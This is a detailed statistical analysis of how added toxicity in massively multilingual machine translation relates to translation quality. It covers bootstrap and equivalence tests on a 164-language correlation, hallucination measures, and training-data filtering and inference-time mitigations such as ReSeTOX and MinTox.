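6. Sort the 10,000 values of r. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, or roughly the 250th and 9,750th values, are the ends of the 95% interval.

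Step 3 is easy to get wrong in code. If a program draws the chrF scores and the toxicity rates separately, it removes any relation between them, and the values of r scatter around zero. Their spread then shows what r would look like if the two were unrelated, not how precisely the test has measured r.

One resample of the Arabic data might include Mesopotamian and Modern Standard Arabic twice each, leave out Moroccan and Ta'izzi-Adeni, and include every other variety once. Its r is 0.40. Another resample would give another value, and the spread of these values estimates how much r would vary if the tester repeated the study with other languages.

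Efron and Gong (1983), in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, worked through a similar case with 15 American law schools. The correlation between the schools' average admission-test scores and their students' average college grades was 0.776. Efron and Gong estimated its standard error as 0.127 from 1,000 resamples, compared with about 0.115 from the usual formula for normal data.

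They also looked at how many resamples are necessary. In simulations with 14 points, 512 resamples estimated the standard error only slightly better than 128, and an infinite number would have improved the estimate very little further. Estimating the ends of an interval takes more resamples than estimating a standard error, because the ends depend on the few most extreme values. Goertzen and Cribbie recommend at least 10,000 for the closely related test described below. With 164 languages this takes seconds, so there is no reason to use fewer.

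More resamples cannot make up for too few languages. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that percentile intervals are much too narrow in small samples, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value noticeably less than 95% of the time. About 35% of the resamples from nine Arabic varieties would lack Modern Standard Arabic, and no resample can include a variety that nobody measured. For nine points, the Fisher interval is probably safer than the percentile interval, even though its assumptions are doubtful. For 164 points, the percentile interval is a reasonable choice.

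### Resampling families and descriptors

Efron and Gong's procedure assumes the points are independent, but related languages are not, so the tester should run the bootstrap a second time, drawing whole language families in step 2.

The second interval would be rough because the 164-language sample has only 18 families. More than a third of the resamples would contain no Indo-European languages, and roughly a quarter would contain all 62 Indo-European languages at least twice.

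Comparing the two intervals gives an estimate of how much information the sample really contains:

effective number of languages ≈ n × (width when resampling languages ÷ width when resampling families)²

Suppose the interval is 0.35 wide when the tester resamples single languages and 0.60 wide when the tester resamples families. The 164 languages then provide about as much information as 56 independent ones. This estimate uses the data instead of guesses about how strongly chrF and toxicity cluster by family. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues do not report a bootstrap by family.

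Sentences raise a similar problem, because HolisticBias repeats each descriptor hundreds of times. In French, "queer" alone produced 218 of the 897 confirmed toxic translations. If all 472,991 sentences were independent, the standard error of the French count would be about 30, or 3% of the count. But they are not independent, and the count depends heavily on whether the list of descriptors includes "queer". When a tester resamples the roughly 600 descriptors, "queer" is missing from about 37% of the resamples and appears at least twice in about 26%. This variation alone gives the French count a standard error of about 218, or 24%.

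To allow for this, the tester draws descriptors with replacement, takes all the sentences that contain each one, and recalculates every language's rate and then r. Every language must get the same draw, because the same descriptor can cause errors in several languages. "Queer", for example, leads to insults in Kinyarwanda, French and Basque, and with separate draws those errors would be resampled as if they were unconnected.

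In Yoruba and Luo, most of the toxic words correspond to "worst" in the template, so resampling descriptors would hardly change these languages' rates. For languages like these, the tester should resample templates as well. There are few templates, so this interval will also be rough. The FLORES-200 sentences behind the chrF scores can be resampled in the same way, although an average over so many sentences is already fairly stable.

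Resampling languages estimates how much r might change with a different set of languages, while resampling descriptors estimates how much it might change for these 164 languages with a different set of test words. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples languages, allows for errors that affect only one language because they are already part of the scatter between languages. It misses errors that many languages share, such as those from "queer" or the nonsense word "doff".

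### Checking the published interval

Fisher's formula gives a quick check on the interval that Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues obtained by bootstrapping. With r = -0.06 and n = 164, z is also -0.060 and its standard error is 1 ÷ √161, or 0.079, which gives a 95% interval from -0.21 to +0.09. The published interval, from -0.23 to +0.12, is about 15% wider, close enough to rule out any gross mistake.

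The extra width may reflect something about the data, but skewed toxicity rates alone don't seem to widen the interval much, even though Fisher's formula assumes normal distributions. The bootstrap interval for source contribution, which uses the same toxicity rates, ran from -0.12 to +0.18. Its width of 0.30 is almost exactly what Fisher's formula gives.

A more likely reason is that some of the most toxic languages have chrF scores far from the average. A resample that includes such a language three times would have a very different r from one that leaves it out. If so, a few languages disproportionately affect the published correlation. A scatter plot would show this, as would recomputing r with each language left out in turn.

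Both intervals treat the 164 languages as independent, so their agreement doesn't show how relatedness among the languages affects the result. If the sample were equivalent to only 50 independent languages, Fisher's interval would run from -0.33 to +0.22.

### How small a correlation the test could find

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a relation that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% when they plan a study. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, Fisher's transformation gives the smallest correlation that n independent languages can detect with that probability:

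z = (1.96 + 0.84) ÷ √(n − 3)

Here 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% power. The tester converts z back into a correlation as before. The table also gives the margin of the 95% interval when the observed correlation is zero.

| Independent languages | Smallest correlation with 80% power | Margin of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.82 | ±0.66 |
| 30 | 0.49 | ±0.36 |
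| 50 | 0.39 | ±0.28 |
| 164 | 0.22 | ±0.15 |
| 385 | 0.14 | ±0.10 |
| 1,200 | 0.08 | ±0.06 |

With 164 independent languages, the test would probably have detected a correlation of -0.3 but could easily have missed one of -0.1. A study of 30 languages, a common size for work that needs labelled data in each language, could miss a correlation of -0.4.

Reducing the margin to ±0.10 takes about 385 independent languages, nearly twice as many as FLORES-200 covers. Using the roughly 1,200 languages that newer models can produce would narrow the interval further, but it would not improve the underlying measurements.

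### Testing whether the correlation is negligible

If a study was unlikely to detect a correlation even if one existed, failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none. Yet a correlation whose interval includes zero is often reported as "no correlation". Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim was based only on a nonsignificant result.

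Goertzen and Cribbie point out that if a non-significant result counted as proof that two variables are unrelated, the easiest way to prove it would be to collect less data. When they simulated a true correlation of 0.2, the result was non-significant in 71% of samples with 50 cases and about half of samples with 100. Researchers who treat non-significance as proof, as is usual, would have wrongly declared the variables unrelated in all of these samples.

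Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses bounds, such as ±0.2, within which a correlation is too small to matter. The starting assumption is that the true correlation lies outside these bounds, and the data have to show otherwise. The usual method consists of two one-sided tests, one against each bound, and both must succeed. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the bounds. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% on its own side.)

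For a correlation, the test against the lower bound −B is

Z = [z(r) − z(−B)] × √(n − 3)

where z( ) is Fisher's transformation. If Z exceeds 1.645, the researcher can reject correlations of −B and below. The test against the upper bound mirrors this one. For the 164-language result the lower bound is the harder to exclude, because r is negative.

The table applies the test to r = -0.06 with 164 independent languages. Its last two columns come from Shieh, who calculated the minimum number of cases with which the usual method can succeed, and the number that gives it 80% power if the true correlation is exactly zero.

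| Bounds | Z | p-value | Minimum cases for any success | Cases for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.30 | 3.17 | 0.001 | 32 | 93 |
| ±0.20 | 1.81 | 0.035 | 69 | 212 |
| ±0.10 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 272 | 854 |

The published result can exclude correlations larger than 0.3 in magnitude. The 95% bootstrap interval lies entirely within ±0.3, so the narrower 90% interval does too. This conclusion does not depend on Fisher's formula.

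With bounds of ±0.2, the result is borderline. Fisher's formula puts the lower end of the 90% interval at -0.19, just inside the bound. The bootstrap interval is wider, and shrinking it in proportion puts the lower end at about -0.20. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues could easily settle this by reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles of their resamples. This is the bootstrap version of the test that Goertzen and Cribbie propose, and in their simulations it was slightly more powerful than the formula-based versions. The documentation of *z_cor_test*, an R function for such tests, points to a ready-made bootstrap version.

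The test could not have succeeded with bounds of ±0.1. With fewer than 272 languages, the 90% interval would be wider than the bounds even if the correlation were exactly zero. With r at -0.06, the test would need about 1,670 independent languages to succeed.

Shieh proposes a different test that can succeed in smaller samples. With 100 cases and bounds of ±0.1, the correlation counts as negligible if r is within about ±0.010. This rule keeps the error rate at 5% but has only 8% power, and a correlation can count as negligible even when its 90% interval extends well beyond the bounds. The test wouldn't help here, because even with 500 cases r would have to be within ±0.028.

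These calculations treat the 164 languages as independent. If they carried only as much information as 50 independent languages, Fisher's formula would still exclude correlations beyond 0.3, but barely (p = 0.04), and the wider bootstrap interval suggests that even this would be in doubt. A bootstrap that resamples whole language families is therefore needed before anyone relies on the bound of 0.3.

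### Choosing the bounds

The conclusion depends on the bounds, so the tester should fix them before seeing the data. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, for example, registered bounds of ±0.15 in advance. With those bounds, the 164-language result would be inconclusive (p = 0.12).

When neither theory nor practice suggests a bound, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to reject. For 164 independent languages, that would be about ±0.23, and the published result would pass the equivalence test. But this bound depends on the number of languages tested, so it doesn't show that a correlation of -0.2 is too small to matter.

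For translation, practice does suggest a bound, because a developer wants to use chrF to decide which languages to test for toxicity. Suppose the developer tests only the quarter of languages with the lowest chrF. If chrF and toxicity were unrelated, this would catch 25% of the languages in the most toxic quarter, the same as picking at random. The table shows how this share rises as the correlation gets stronger, assuming both measures are roughly normal after a suitable transformation.

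| Correlation between chrF and toxicity | Share of the most toxic quarter caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| -0.1 | 29% |
| -0.23 | 35% |
| -0.3 | 38% |
| -0.8 | 68% |

Even at a correlation of -0.3, the developer would miss more than 60% of the languages with the most added toxicity. At -0.23, the lower end of the published interval, the developer would miss 65%. A bound of ±0.3 is defensible for this purpose, and the correlation would have to be far stronger before chrF could replace a toxicity test.

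A researcher who wants to know whether poor translation contributes to added toxicity at all needs a much tighter bound on the correlation. A correlation of -0.1 would be useless for choosing languages, but it could reflect a real cause in some of them. The 164-language test cannot distinguish a correlation of that size from zero.

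## How toxic errors arise and whether better translation removes them

A correlation across languages does not show how an insult gets into a particular translation. Better systems should produce fewer insults if the cause is the same weaknesses that make translations clumsy or wrong. But a system could improve a great deal and still produce insults if they come from a few bad examples in its training data.

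### Mistranslation and hallucination

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues propose that added toxicity can come from mistranslation, as when "gangly" is translated as "malparit", or from hallucination. In their example of hallucination, the model translated "I love being chubby" into French as "J'adore être une grosse chatte". "Grosse" is a blunt but defensible translation of "chubby", but nothing in the English corresponds to "chatte", a vulgar word for the female genitals.

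Mistranslation and hallucination call for different remedies. A model that has learned the wrong translation of "gangly" needs better examples of that word. Better examples of "chubby" may not help when a model hallucinates, because it is then only partly using the source.

A bilingual reader can usually tell which of the two happened, but the 164-language test produced roughly 280,000 flagged translations. The researchers therefore used ALTI+, a method that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2022. A translation model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it draws on the source sentence and on the words it has already written. ALTI+ estimates how much every one of those tokens contributed to the next one. It does this within each layer of the network and then combines the layers, which traces the final choice back to the input. The source contribution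 is the part that comes from the source tokens:

source contribution = contributions of all source tokens ÷ contributions of all tokens

If the English words accounted for 30% of the choice of "chatte" and the French words before it for 70%, the source contribution would be 30%. A low value suggests that the model was continuing its own sentence more than translating.

ALTI+ also aligns each translated word with the source word that contributed most to it. Of the toxic words in the test, 75.6% align with a HolisticBias descriptor such as "gangly", 17.4% with a word in the template and 7.0% with the noun. Because ALTI+ aligns even hallucinated words with a source word, some of the 75.6% may not be mistranslations of descriptors.

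### Source contributions of toxic words

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues consider a word much more likely to be a hallucination if its source contribution is below 40%. Among words aligned with descriptors, 45.6% of toxic words and 54.8% of non-toxic words had a source contribution above 40%. They conclude that a good part of added toxicity comes from mistranslation, and that hallucination probably contributes too.

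These figures do not represent 45.6% mistranslations and 54.4% hallucinations. The same rule would class 45.2% of the harmless descriptor translations as hallucinations, and a model that hallucinated that often would be useless. The researchers also chose the 40% threshold because toxicity was especially high in a region below it, so some association with toxicity was inevitable.

About 0.30% of all translations contain a toxic word aligned with the descriptor. Combined with the shares above, this gives a rate of about 0.36% when the source contribution is below 40% and 0.25% when it is above. Even if low source contribution directly caused toxicity, raising it above 40% for every word would remove only about a sixth of these cases.

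The average source contributions are closer still, at 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for non-toxic ones. A 0.6-point gap in the averages can accompany a 9-point gap in the shares below 40% because that threshold lies in the middle of the distribution, where a small shift moves many words across it. The distribution for toxic words also seems lopsided, since more than half of them are below 40% but their average is above it. A minority must therefore have quite high source contributions. That would fit a mixture of hallucinations and confident mistranslations, though the averages alone are not enough to prove it.

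The researchers looked for a second warning sign in how stable a translation is. HolisticBias puts each descriptor into the same template with 30 different nouns, and a model that knows the descriptor should translate it in much the same way each time. They measured this with Gini impurity:

Gini impurity = 1 − Σpᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of the 30 sentences in which the model used word i for the descriptor. The value is 0 if the model always chose the same word and 0.97 if it chose a different one each time. A value above 0.90 means the choices varied more than if the model had used ten words equally often. Grammatical gender is unlikely to explain that much variation, because it could produce only two or three forms of an adjective.

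Translations with a source contribution below 40% and an impurity above 0.90 had a toxicity rate of 0.60%, twice the overall rate. They made up 11.0% of all translations and 22.3% of the toxic ones. In 20 held-out languages, these shares were almost the same, at 11.4% and 22.4%, so the pattern doesn't depend on the languages in which the researchers found it. The pattern was stronger where toxicity was more common. These translations had 1.82 times the overall rate in languages with toxicity rates above 0.5%, compared with 1.25 times in languages with rates below 0.1%.

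This is some of the best evidence that uncertainty about a word contributes to added toxicity. It would work very poorly as a detector, though, because 99.4% of the translations it flags contain no toxic word for the descriptor, and it misses more than three quarters of the translations that do contain one. Many toxic errors must therefore be stable, meaning the model consistently translates a descriptor into the same insult.

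### Within languages and across them

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues also compared toxic and non-toxic translations within each language. The median source contribution differed significantly between the two groups in 84% of the languages with any toxicity, but the test they used (Mood's median test) detects differences in either direction. When they tested whether low source contributions were more common among toxic translations, the result was significant in 59% of languages.

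Large samples make such results easy to get. With 900 toxic words, about as many as the detector flagged in French, a 9-point difference in the share above 40% would be more than five standard errors. The tests also treat every sentence as independent, although nearly a quarter of the confirmed French cases come from one word, "queer". The true shares of languages with a reliable difference are probably lower than 84% and 59%.

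The association disappears across languages, with a Pearson's r of only +0.02 between average source contribution and toxicity rate. Spearman's rho was +0.13, with a 95% interval from -0.03 to +0.27. If anything, this hints at more toxicity in languages where the model relies more on the source, the opposite of what we would expect if hallucination caused the toxicity.

There is no contradiction here. In the invented example below, low source contribution multiplies the risk of toxicity by 1.5 in every language.

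| Language | Share of words with low source contribution | Toxicity rate among these | Toxicity rate among the rest | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.60% | 0.40% | 0.46% |
| B | 50% | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| C | 70% | 0.51% | 0.34% | 0.46% |

The correlation between the share of low-contribution words and the overall rate of added toxicity is close to zero, because language B has less added toxicity for some other reason. Its word list might be shorter, or the model might happen to translate "queer" with a polite word.

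In the real data, these other reasons outweigh source contribution. At the risks calculated above (0.36% and 0.25%), a language in which 70% of words had low source contributions would have about 16% more toxicity than one in which 30% did. Measured rates differ more than twentyfold between the languages below 0.1% and those above 2%, so a 16% difference would be too small to see in a scatter plot of 164 languages.

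The average source contribution may also differ between languages for reasons unrelated to hallucination. If a model splits the words of a language into many pieces, it can often predict the later pieces from the earlier ones, which lowers the source contribution even in a perfect translation.

Poor translation could raise the risk of an insult in every language even if the correlation between chrF and added toxicity across languages is close to zero. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to compare good and bad translations into the same language, or change the system and measure whether added toxicity changes.

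### Hallucinations and quality in the M2M models

The link with quality at first seems much closer in the M2M-100 models, in which Guerreiro and colleagues found toxic hallucinations in 2023. The table gives the average hallucination rate over 16 low-resource translation directions to and from English, and its correlation with COMET-22, a neural quality metric. SMaLL100 is a small model trained on the outputs of the largest M2M model.

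| Model | Parameters | Hallucination rate | Correlation with COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M (S) | 418 million | 15.2% | -0.82 |
| M2M (M) | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | -0.80 |
| M2M (L) | 12 billion | 11.2% | -0.85 |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | -0.39 |

Part of the strong correlation is built into the measurements. A translation unrelated to its source gets a low COMET score, so the average falls noticeably when more than one translation in ten is like that. Guerreiro and colleagues also dropped suspected hallucinations that scored well on either of two other quality metrics. By contrast, added toxicity affects about one translation in 280 in the 164-language test, and it usually changes one word, which barely lowers a quality score.

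SMaLL100 hallucinated far less than its much larger teacher, and its hallucination rate correlated only weakly with translation quality (-0.39). With only 16 directions, the 95% interval runs from about -0.74 to +0.13, so the true correlation may not be weak. Guerreiro and colleagues point to two design choices that may explain the lower rate. The training data included equal amounts for every translation direction, and the part of the network that writes the translation has 3 layers instead of 12, which may make it rely more on the source. They stress that the lower rate does not necessarily mean SMaLL100 translated better.

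Toxic hallucinations occur almost only in low-resource languages such as Tamil, and larger models did not reliably produce fewer of them. For Tamil, this is little evidence about whether better translation would help, because the largest model was no better at translating into the language. Its COMET-22 score from English into Tamil was 50.1, compared with 54.3 for M2M (S).

The exact matches for toxic phrases in the web text behind the training data are stronger evidence that these errors have a specific source. SMaLL100 also produced copies of its teacher's toxic hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can inherit them from its teacher, although SMaLL100 also trained on part of the same data. Another experiment fits this explanation: when an M2M model produced a translation detached from the source text, switching to another M2M model often failed to correct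 it. Switching to NLLB-200, which had different training data, worked much better.

### A small model and its teacher

Comparing two sizes of NLLB-200 tests more directly whether better translation reduces added toxicity. On HolisticBias, the average rate of added toxicity was 0.38% for the model with 600 million parameters and 0.36% for the one with 3.3 billion, a reduction of only about 5%.

"Lesbian", "gay", "queer" and "barrel-chested" were among the most toxic descriptors in both the smaller and the larger model. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues say such similar results are to be expected, since the smaller model was distilled, meaning its developers trained it to reproduce the larger model's probabilities. It would be fairer to compare a small and a large model trained separately on the same data.

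In one case, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, often translating "doff" as an insult when the smaller model did not. It apparently mistook "doff" for the slang word "dof". The researchers suggest that the larger model was better at guessing the meaning of misspelled slang, in which case its greater knowledge of English caused the toxicity.

### Filtering the training data

If toxic errors come from bad training examples, removing those examples should remove the errors. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues tested this on the eight languages that native speakers had checked. For each language, they trained small models from scratch to translate from English, using different versions of the training data. The main filter removed every sentence pair whose two sides had different numbers of toxic words. It was meant to remove added toxicity, but as described, it also removes pairs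 whose translation lacks a toxic word found in the source.

| Target language | Hits without filter | Hits with filter | Reduction | chrF without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 129 | 89% | 50.7, 50.2 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 360 | 81% | 62.5, 62.4 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 101 | 1 | 99% | 17.4, 17.1 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 17 | 0 | 100% | 10.9, 11.1 |
| French | 7,168 | 966 | 87% | 46.4, 62.9 |
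| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 70 | 98% | 47.4, 47.0 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 247 | 89% | 50.1, 50.0 |
| Western Persian | 700 | 80 | 89% | 48.2, 48.3 |

Outside French, chrF changed by half a point or less. The French baseline of 46.4 is almost certainly a misprint or a failed training run, because all three filtered French models scored about 63. One of them, trained with a milder filter that removed only pairs whose counts differed by more than one, had 6,071 hits and a chrF of 63.2. Relative to that model, the main filter still cut French hits by 84% and lowered chrF by 0.3 points.

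The milder filter's results also suggest how much chance affects these counts. The filter should have reduced toxicity a little, but hits rose by 18% in Basque and 21% in Persian. The researchers seem to have trained each version only once, so differences of that size may be due to chance. Reductions of 80% or more in every language are harder to attribute to chance.

This experiment can test cause in a way that a correlation across languages cannot, because it changes only the training pairs and keeps the language, test sentences and word list the same. Differences between languages in word lists or grammar therefore can't explain the result. At least in these small models, mismatched training pairs cause most of the toxicity that the detector finds, and toxicity can fall by about nine tenths without a change in chrF.

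The true reduction may be smaller than the measured one, because the filter presumably counts toxic words with the same lists as the detector. A model trained on few target-side examples of a listed insult will rarely produce it, but it may have learned to produce unlisted insults, which the test would not count.

If the toxic hits from the small unfiltered models come from HolisticBias, as seems likely from their number, Catalan had 12 times as many as with NLLB-200 (1,910 against 158), and Basque had a quarter as many (1,167 against 4,802). Basque was therefore much worse than Catalan with NLLB-200 but better with the small models. A language's added-toxicity rate evidently depends heavily on the translation system and its data.

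The filtering experiment leaves open the reverse question of whether raising translation quality would lower toxicity. A direct test would train two models on data that includes the mismatched pairs and give one of them much more clean data.

### Correcting toxic words during translation

Filtering requires a developer to retrain the model. Two other methods change the translation as the model generates it. Both rely on beam search, in which the model keeps several candidate translations (usually five in these experiments) and outputs the one with the highest probability.

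*ReSeTOX* runs a toxicity detector on the unfinished translation. If it detects toxicity, the method makes one small adjustment to the model's stored attention values, meant to make toxic continuations less likely while keeping the other probabilities close to what they were. The model then scores its candidates again.

The method reduced added toxicity by 57% across 164 languages and kept 99.5% of the BLEU score. The BLEU figure comes from FLORES-200, where there is hardly any added toxicity to correct, so it mostly shows that the method leaves harmless sentences alone. It did not always do so, since BLEU and chrF both fell significantly in 37 of 158 languages.

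The method tends to work better where source contributions are low. The correlation between a language's average source contribution and its reduction in toxicity was -0.39 among low-resource languages but only -0.07 among high-resource ones. *ReSeTOX* interprets this as a sign that the method corrects hallucinations better than mistranslations. That makes sense, because changing how the model uses its context can't supply a word the model never learned. In one example, "dreadlocked grandfathers" was translated into Spanish as "abuelos con tetas" (grandfathers with tits). The method changed this to "abuelos atrevidos" (daring grandfathers), which is no longer toxic but is still a mistranslation.

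MinTox is simpler. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Translate the sentence as usual and search the output for toxic words.
2. If there are any, check whether the source is toxic too. If it is, keep the translation.
3. If the source is clean, translate again and ban the toxic words that the detector found.

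MinTox removed between 25% and 95% of added toxicity, depending on the type of text and on whether the output was text or speech. Speech was harder because MinTox bans toxic words only in the text that the system writes first, and the later steps that turn this text into sound can still introduce errors. The speech recognition that the researchers needed for the evaluation can also make errors.

They also compared the two methods directly, using the smaller NLLB-200 model.

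| | Added toxicity, HolisticBias | Estimated quality, HolisticBias | BLEU, FLORES-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.407% | 3.99 | 17.96 |
| ReSeTOX | 0.232% | 3.33 | 16.59 |
| MinTox | 0.030% | 3.73 | 17.29 |

In this comparison, ReSeTOX reduced toxicity by 43% instead of 57% and kept about 92% of BLEU instead of 99.5%. The averages may cover different languages, which could explain some of the discrepancy. On HolisticBias, quality was estimated with BLASER 2.0, a metric that needs no reference translation. The estimates fell with both methods, so removing insults did not make the translations better overall.

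MinTox is almost guaranteed to greatly reduce detected toxicity, since it bans the words the detector flags. The replacement words are better evidence of what caused the errors. When the Catalan translation of "plump father" contained "estúpid" (stupid), the ban produced "robust", which is correct. The model evidently had a suitable word available but ranked it too low. For "a hearing-impaired girl", the ban changed "una noia de merda" (a shitty girl) to "una noia de l'herring", which is nonsense, because the model had no good alternative. For "hunky grandma", the ban replaced "idiota" with "burra", which is also an insult but one the detector missed.

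Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues list six such outcomes but do not report how often each occurs. Counting them in a few hundred sentences per language would take little work and would give a rough estimate of how much added toxicity comes from words the model has not learned and how much from a bad choice between words it has learned.

Native speakers checked the speech translations into Catalan and Spanish. After the correction, confirmed toxic outputs fell from 231 to 21 in Catalan and from 826 to 59 in Spanish. The speakers also found 17 toxic Spanish outputs that the detector still missed, so the true reduction in Spanish was 91% rather than 93%. Most of the remaining Catalan cases were the word "porqueria" (filth, rubbish), which the model could still write by assembling it from different pieces.

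The researchers suspect that many toxic errors arise because models cannot translate rare words accurately. They propose giving models something like a dictionary, and expect added toxicity to fall as a side effect. This is the most plausible way for better translation to reduce toxicity, but improving only the translation of rare words might hardly change a language's chrF score.

### Translation with large language models

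NLLB-200 and M2M-100 have one part that reads the source and another that writes the translation. Large language models, which many developers used as translators by 2025, process the source and the translation as one continuous text and can make other kinds of errors. Guerreiro and colleagues found that in early 2023 ChatGPT often hallucinated by answering in the wrong language, adding text or explaining why it could not translate.

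Alastruey and colleagues compared two systems of each kind in their 2026 toxicity test. The table shows the systems' flagging rates and chrF++ scores for translation into English, both measured on the BOUQuET text collection.

| System | Type | Flagged for added toxicity | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-NLLB | Separate reader and writer | 0.69% | 41.3 |
| OMT-LLaMA | Language model | 0.52% | 40.6 |
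| Gemma 3 | Language model | 0.25% | 39.4 |
| NLLB-200 | Separate reader and writer | 1.10% | 37.9 |

OMT-LLaMA's chrF++ score is for its largest version. The weakest translator had the highest rate of flagged translations, but the strongest had almost three times as many as Gemma 3. Four systems are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

Alastruey and colleagues also noticed that the average toxicity score rose slightly when the language models translated out of English, but fell with the other two systems. They suspect that the architecture causes this difference. However, the average includes thousands of harmless sentences whose scores shift a little, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the translations contain more insults.

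Language models can also hallucinate less while translation quality stays the same. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) had the 7-billion-parameter model ALMA-7B-R translate millions of English news sentences. They collected the hallucinations, paired them with better translations and trained the model to prefer the better translations. Hallucinations fell by 96% on average in the five target languages and by 89% in three languages not used in this training. Overall quality in the five target languages held steady.

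The rates before this training don't simply follow resource level. They were 0.46% for Chinese, 0.08% for Icelandic and 0.01% for German, although Chinese has far more training data than Icelandic. Tang and colleagues did not measure toxicity, so their result shows only that a developer can nearly eliminate one of the two routes without improving ordinary translation.

Rates can be much higher for languages with little data. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), annotators checked five language models' translations between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language of Bangladesh and India. With ordinary prompts, typically 15 to 17% of the outputs contained hallucinated or inconsistent content. A prompt with information about Sylheti lowered this to between 12.6% and 13.8%. These figures cover a much wider range of errors than those for ALMA-7B-R,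 and neither set measures toxicity.

The clearest sign of toxic hallucination in recent language models comes from the languages they translate worst. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems on health information in 36 languages. It reports racist, sexist or violent hallucinations in translations from low-resource languages into English, especially from Dinka and Kanuri. GPT-5.4 had a chrF++ of 18.7 for Dinka and 31.3 for Kanuri, compared with 69.1 for Arabic. This supports the view that very poor translation comes with toxic errors. However, these translations were into English, while the 164-language test translated out of English. The paper also gives examples without a rate for each language, so it can't show whether toxicity keeps falling once a system translates a language reasonably well.

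## Why a null correlation does not clear the system

Across 164 languages, added toxicity hardly varied with translation quality. A correlation cannot show that the system has no toxicity problem, or even that the problem is no greater in the languages it translates worst. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues draw neither conclusion. They write that there is "no discernible correlation", which describes only what their data could reveal.

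### The correlation ignores how high the rates are

If every rate in the test were ten times as high, the average would be 3.6% instead of 0.36%, and the system would have produced about 2.8 million toxic translations instead of 280,000. Pearson's r would still be -0.06, because its numerator and denominator would both grow tenfold.

The table compares two invented systems, each with five target languages.

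| chrF | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Average rate | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0.003% | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.003% | -1 |
| System B | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.04% | 0 |

System A has a perfect negative correlation between chrF and added toxicity, but even its worst language has only one toxic translation in 20,000. System B has no correlation, yet it adds toxicity about 350 times as often. A choice between them on safety grounds should therefore depend on the rates and not on r.

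### What the interval still allows

The 95% interval for r runs from -0.23 to +0.12, so it includes weak negative correlations as well as zero. Even a weak correlation can go with a sizeable difference in rates. Suppose chrF has a standard deviation of 10 points across languages and the added-toxicity rate has one of 0.6 percentage points. (Both values are guesses, though the second is roughly what the published distribution suggests.) The fitted line then gives these rates:

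| r | Rate at 10 chrF points below average | Rate at 10 points above average |
|---|---|---|
| -0.23 | 0.50% | 0.22% |
| -0.06 | 0.40% | 0.32% |
| +0.12 | 0.29% | 0.43% |

At the lower end of the interval, the worse-translated languages have more than twice the toxicity of the better-translated ones, or about 1,300 extra toxic translations per language on the HolisticBias sentences. r is still small because individual languages scatter so widely around the line.

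*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a statistical guide for biologists, describes the likelihood ratio, which, unlike a non-significant result, can support a null hypothesis. The ratio compares how probable the observed data are under two specific hypotheses. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of 8 is moderately strong evidence and 32 is strong. Using Fisher's formula and assuming 164 independent languages, an observed r of -0.06 is about 110 times as likely if the true correlation is zero as if it is -0.3. The ratio drops to 3.9 against a true correlation of -0.2 and to 0.85 against -0.1, so the data fit a correlation of -0.1 slightly better than a correlation of zero.

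These ratios shrink if related languages provide partly the same evidence. With the equivalent of 50 independent languages, the ratio against a correlation of -0.3 drops from 110 to 4. The test is therefore fairly good evidence against a strong relation and almost no evidence against a weak one, which agrees with the equivalence tests.

### Measurement error shrinks the correlation

The interval describes the measured scores, and random errors in those scores pull r towards zero. Charles Spearman gave a formula for this in 1904. It uses the reliability of each measure, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences instead of error:

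observed r = true r × √(reliability of chrF × reliability of the toxicity rate)

No one has published reliabilities for the 164-language test, but illustrative values of 0.6 for chrF and 0.5 for toxicity show how much measurement error could matter. Correcting for it means dividing each correlation by the square root of 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.55. The published estimate then goes from -0.06 to about -0.11, and the lower end of its interval goes from -0.23 to -0.42. The corrected interval, -0.42 to +0.22, still includes zero, so the correction does not establish a relation between quality and toxicity, but the test may be compatible with a much stronger one than the published interval suggests.

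Testing more languages would not solve this. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, point out that some measurement errors do not cancel out as the sample grows. In one of their examples, the true correlation is 0.8 and the error variance is three quarters of the true variance in both measures. The expected correlation is then 0.46, whatever the sample size.

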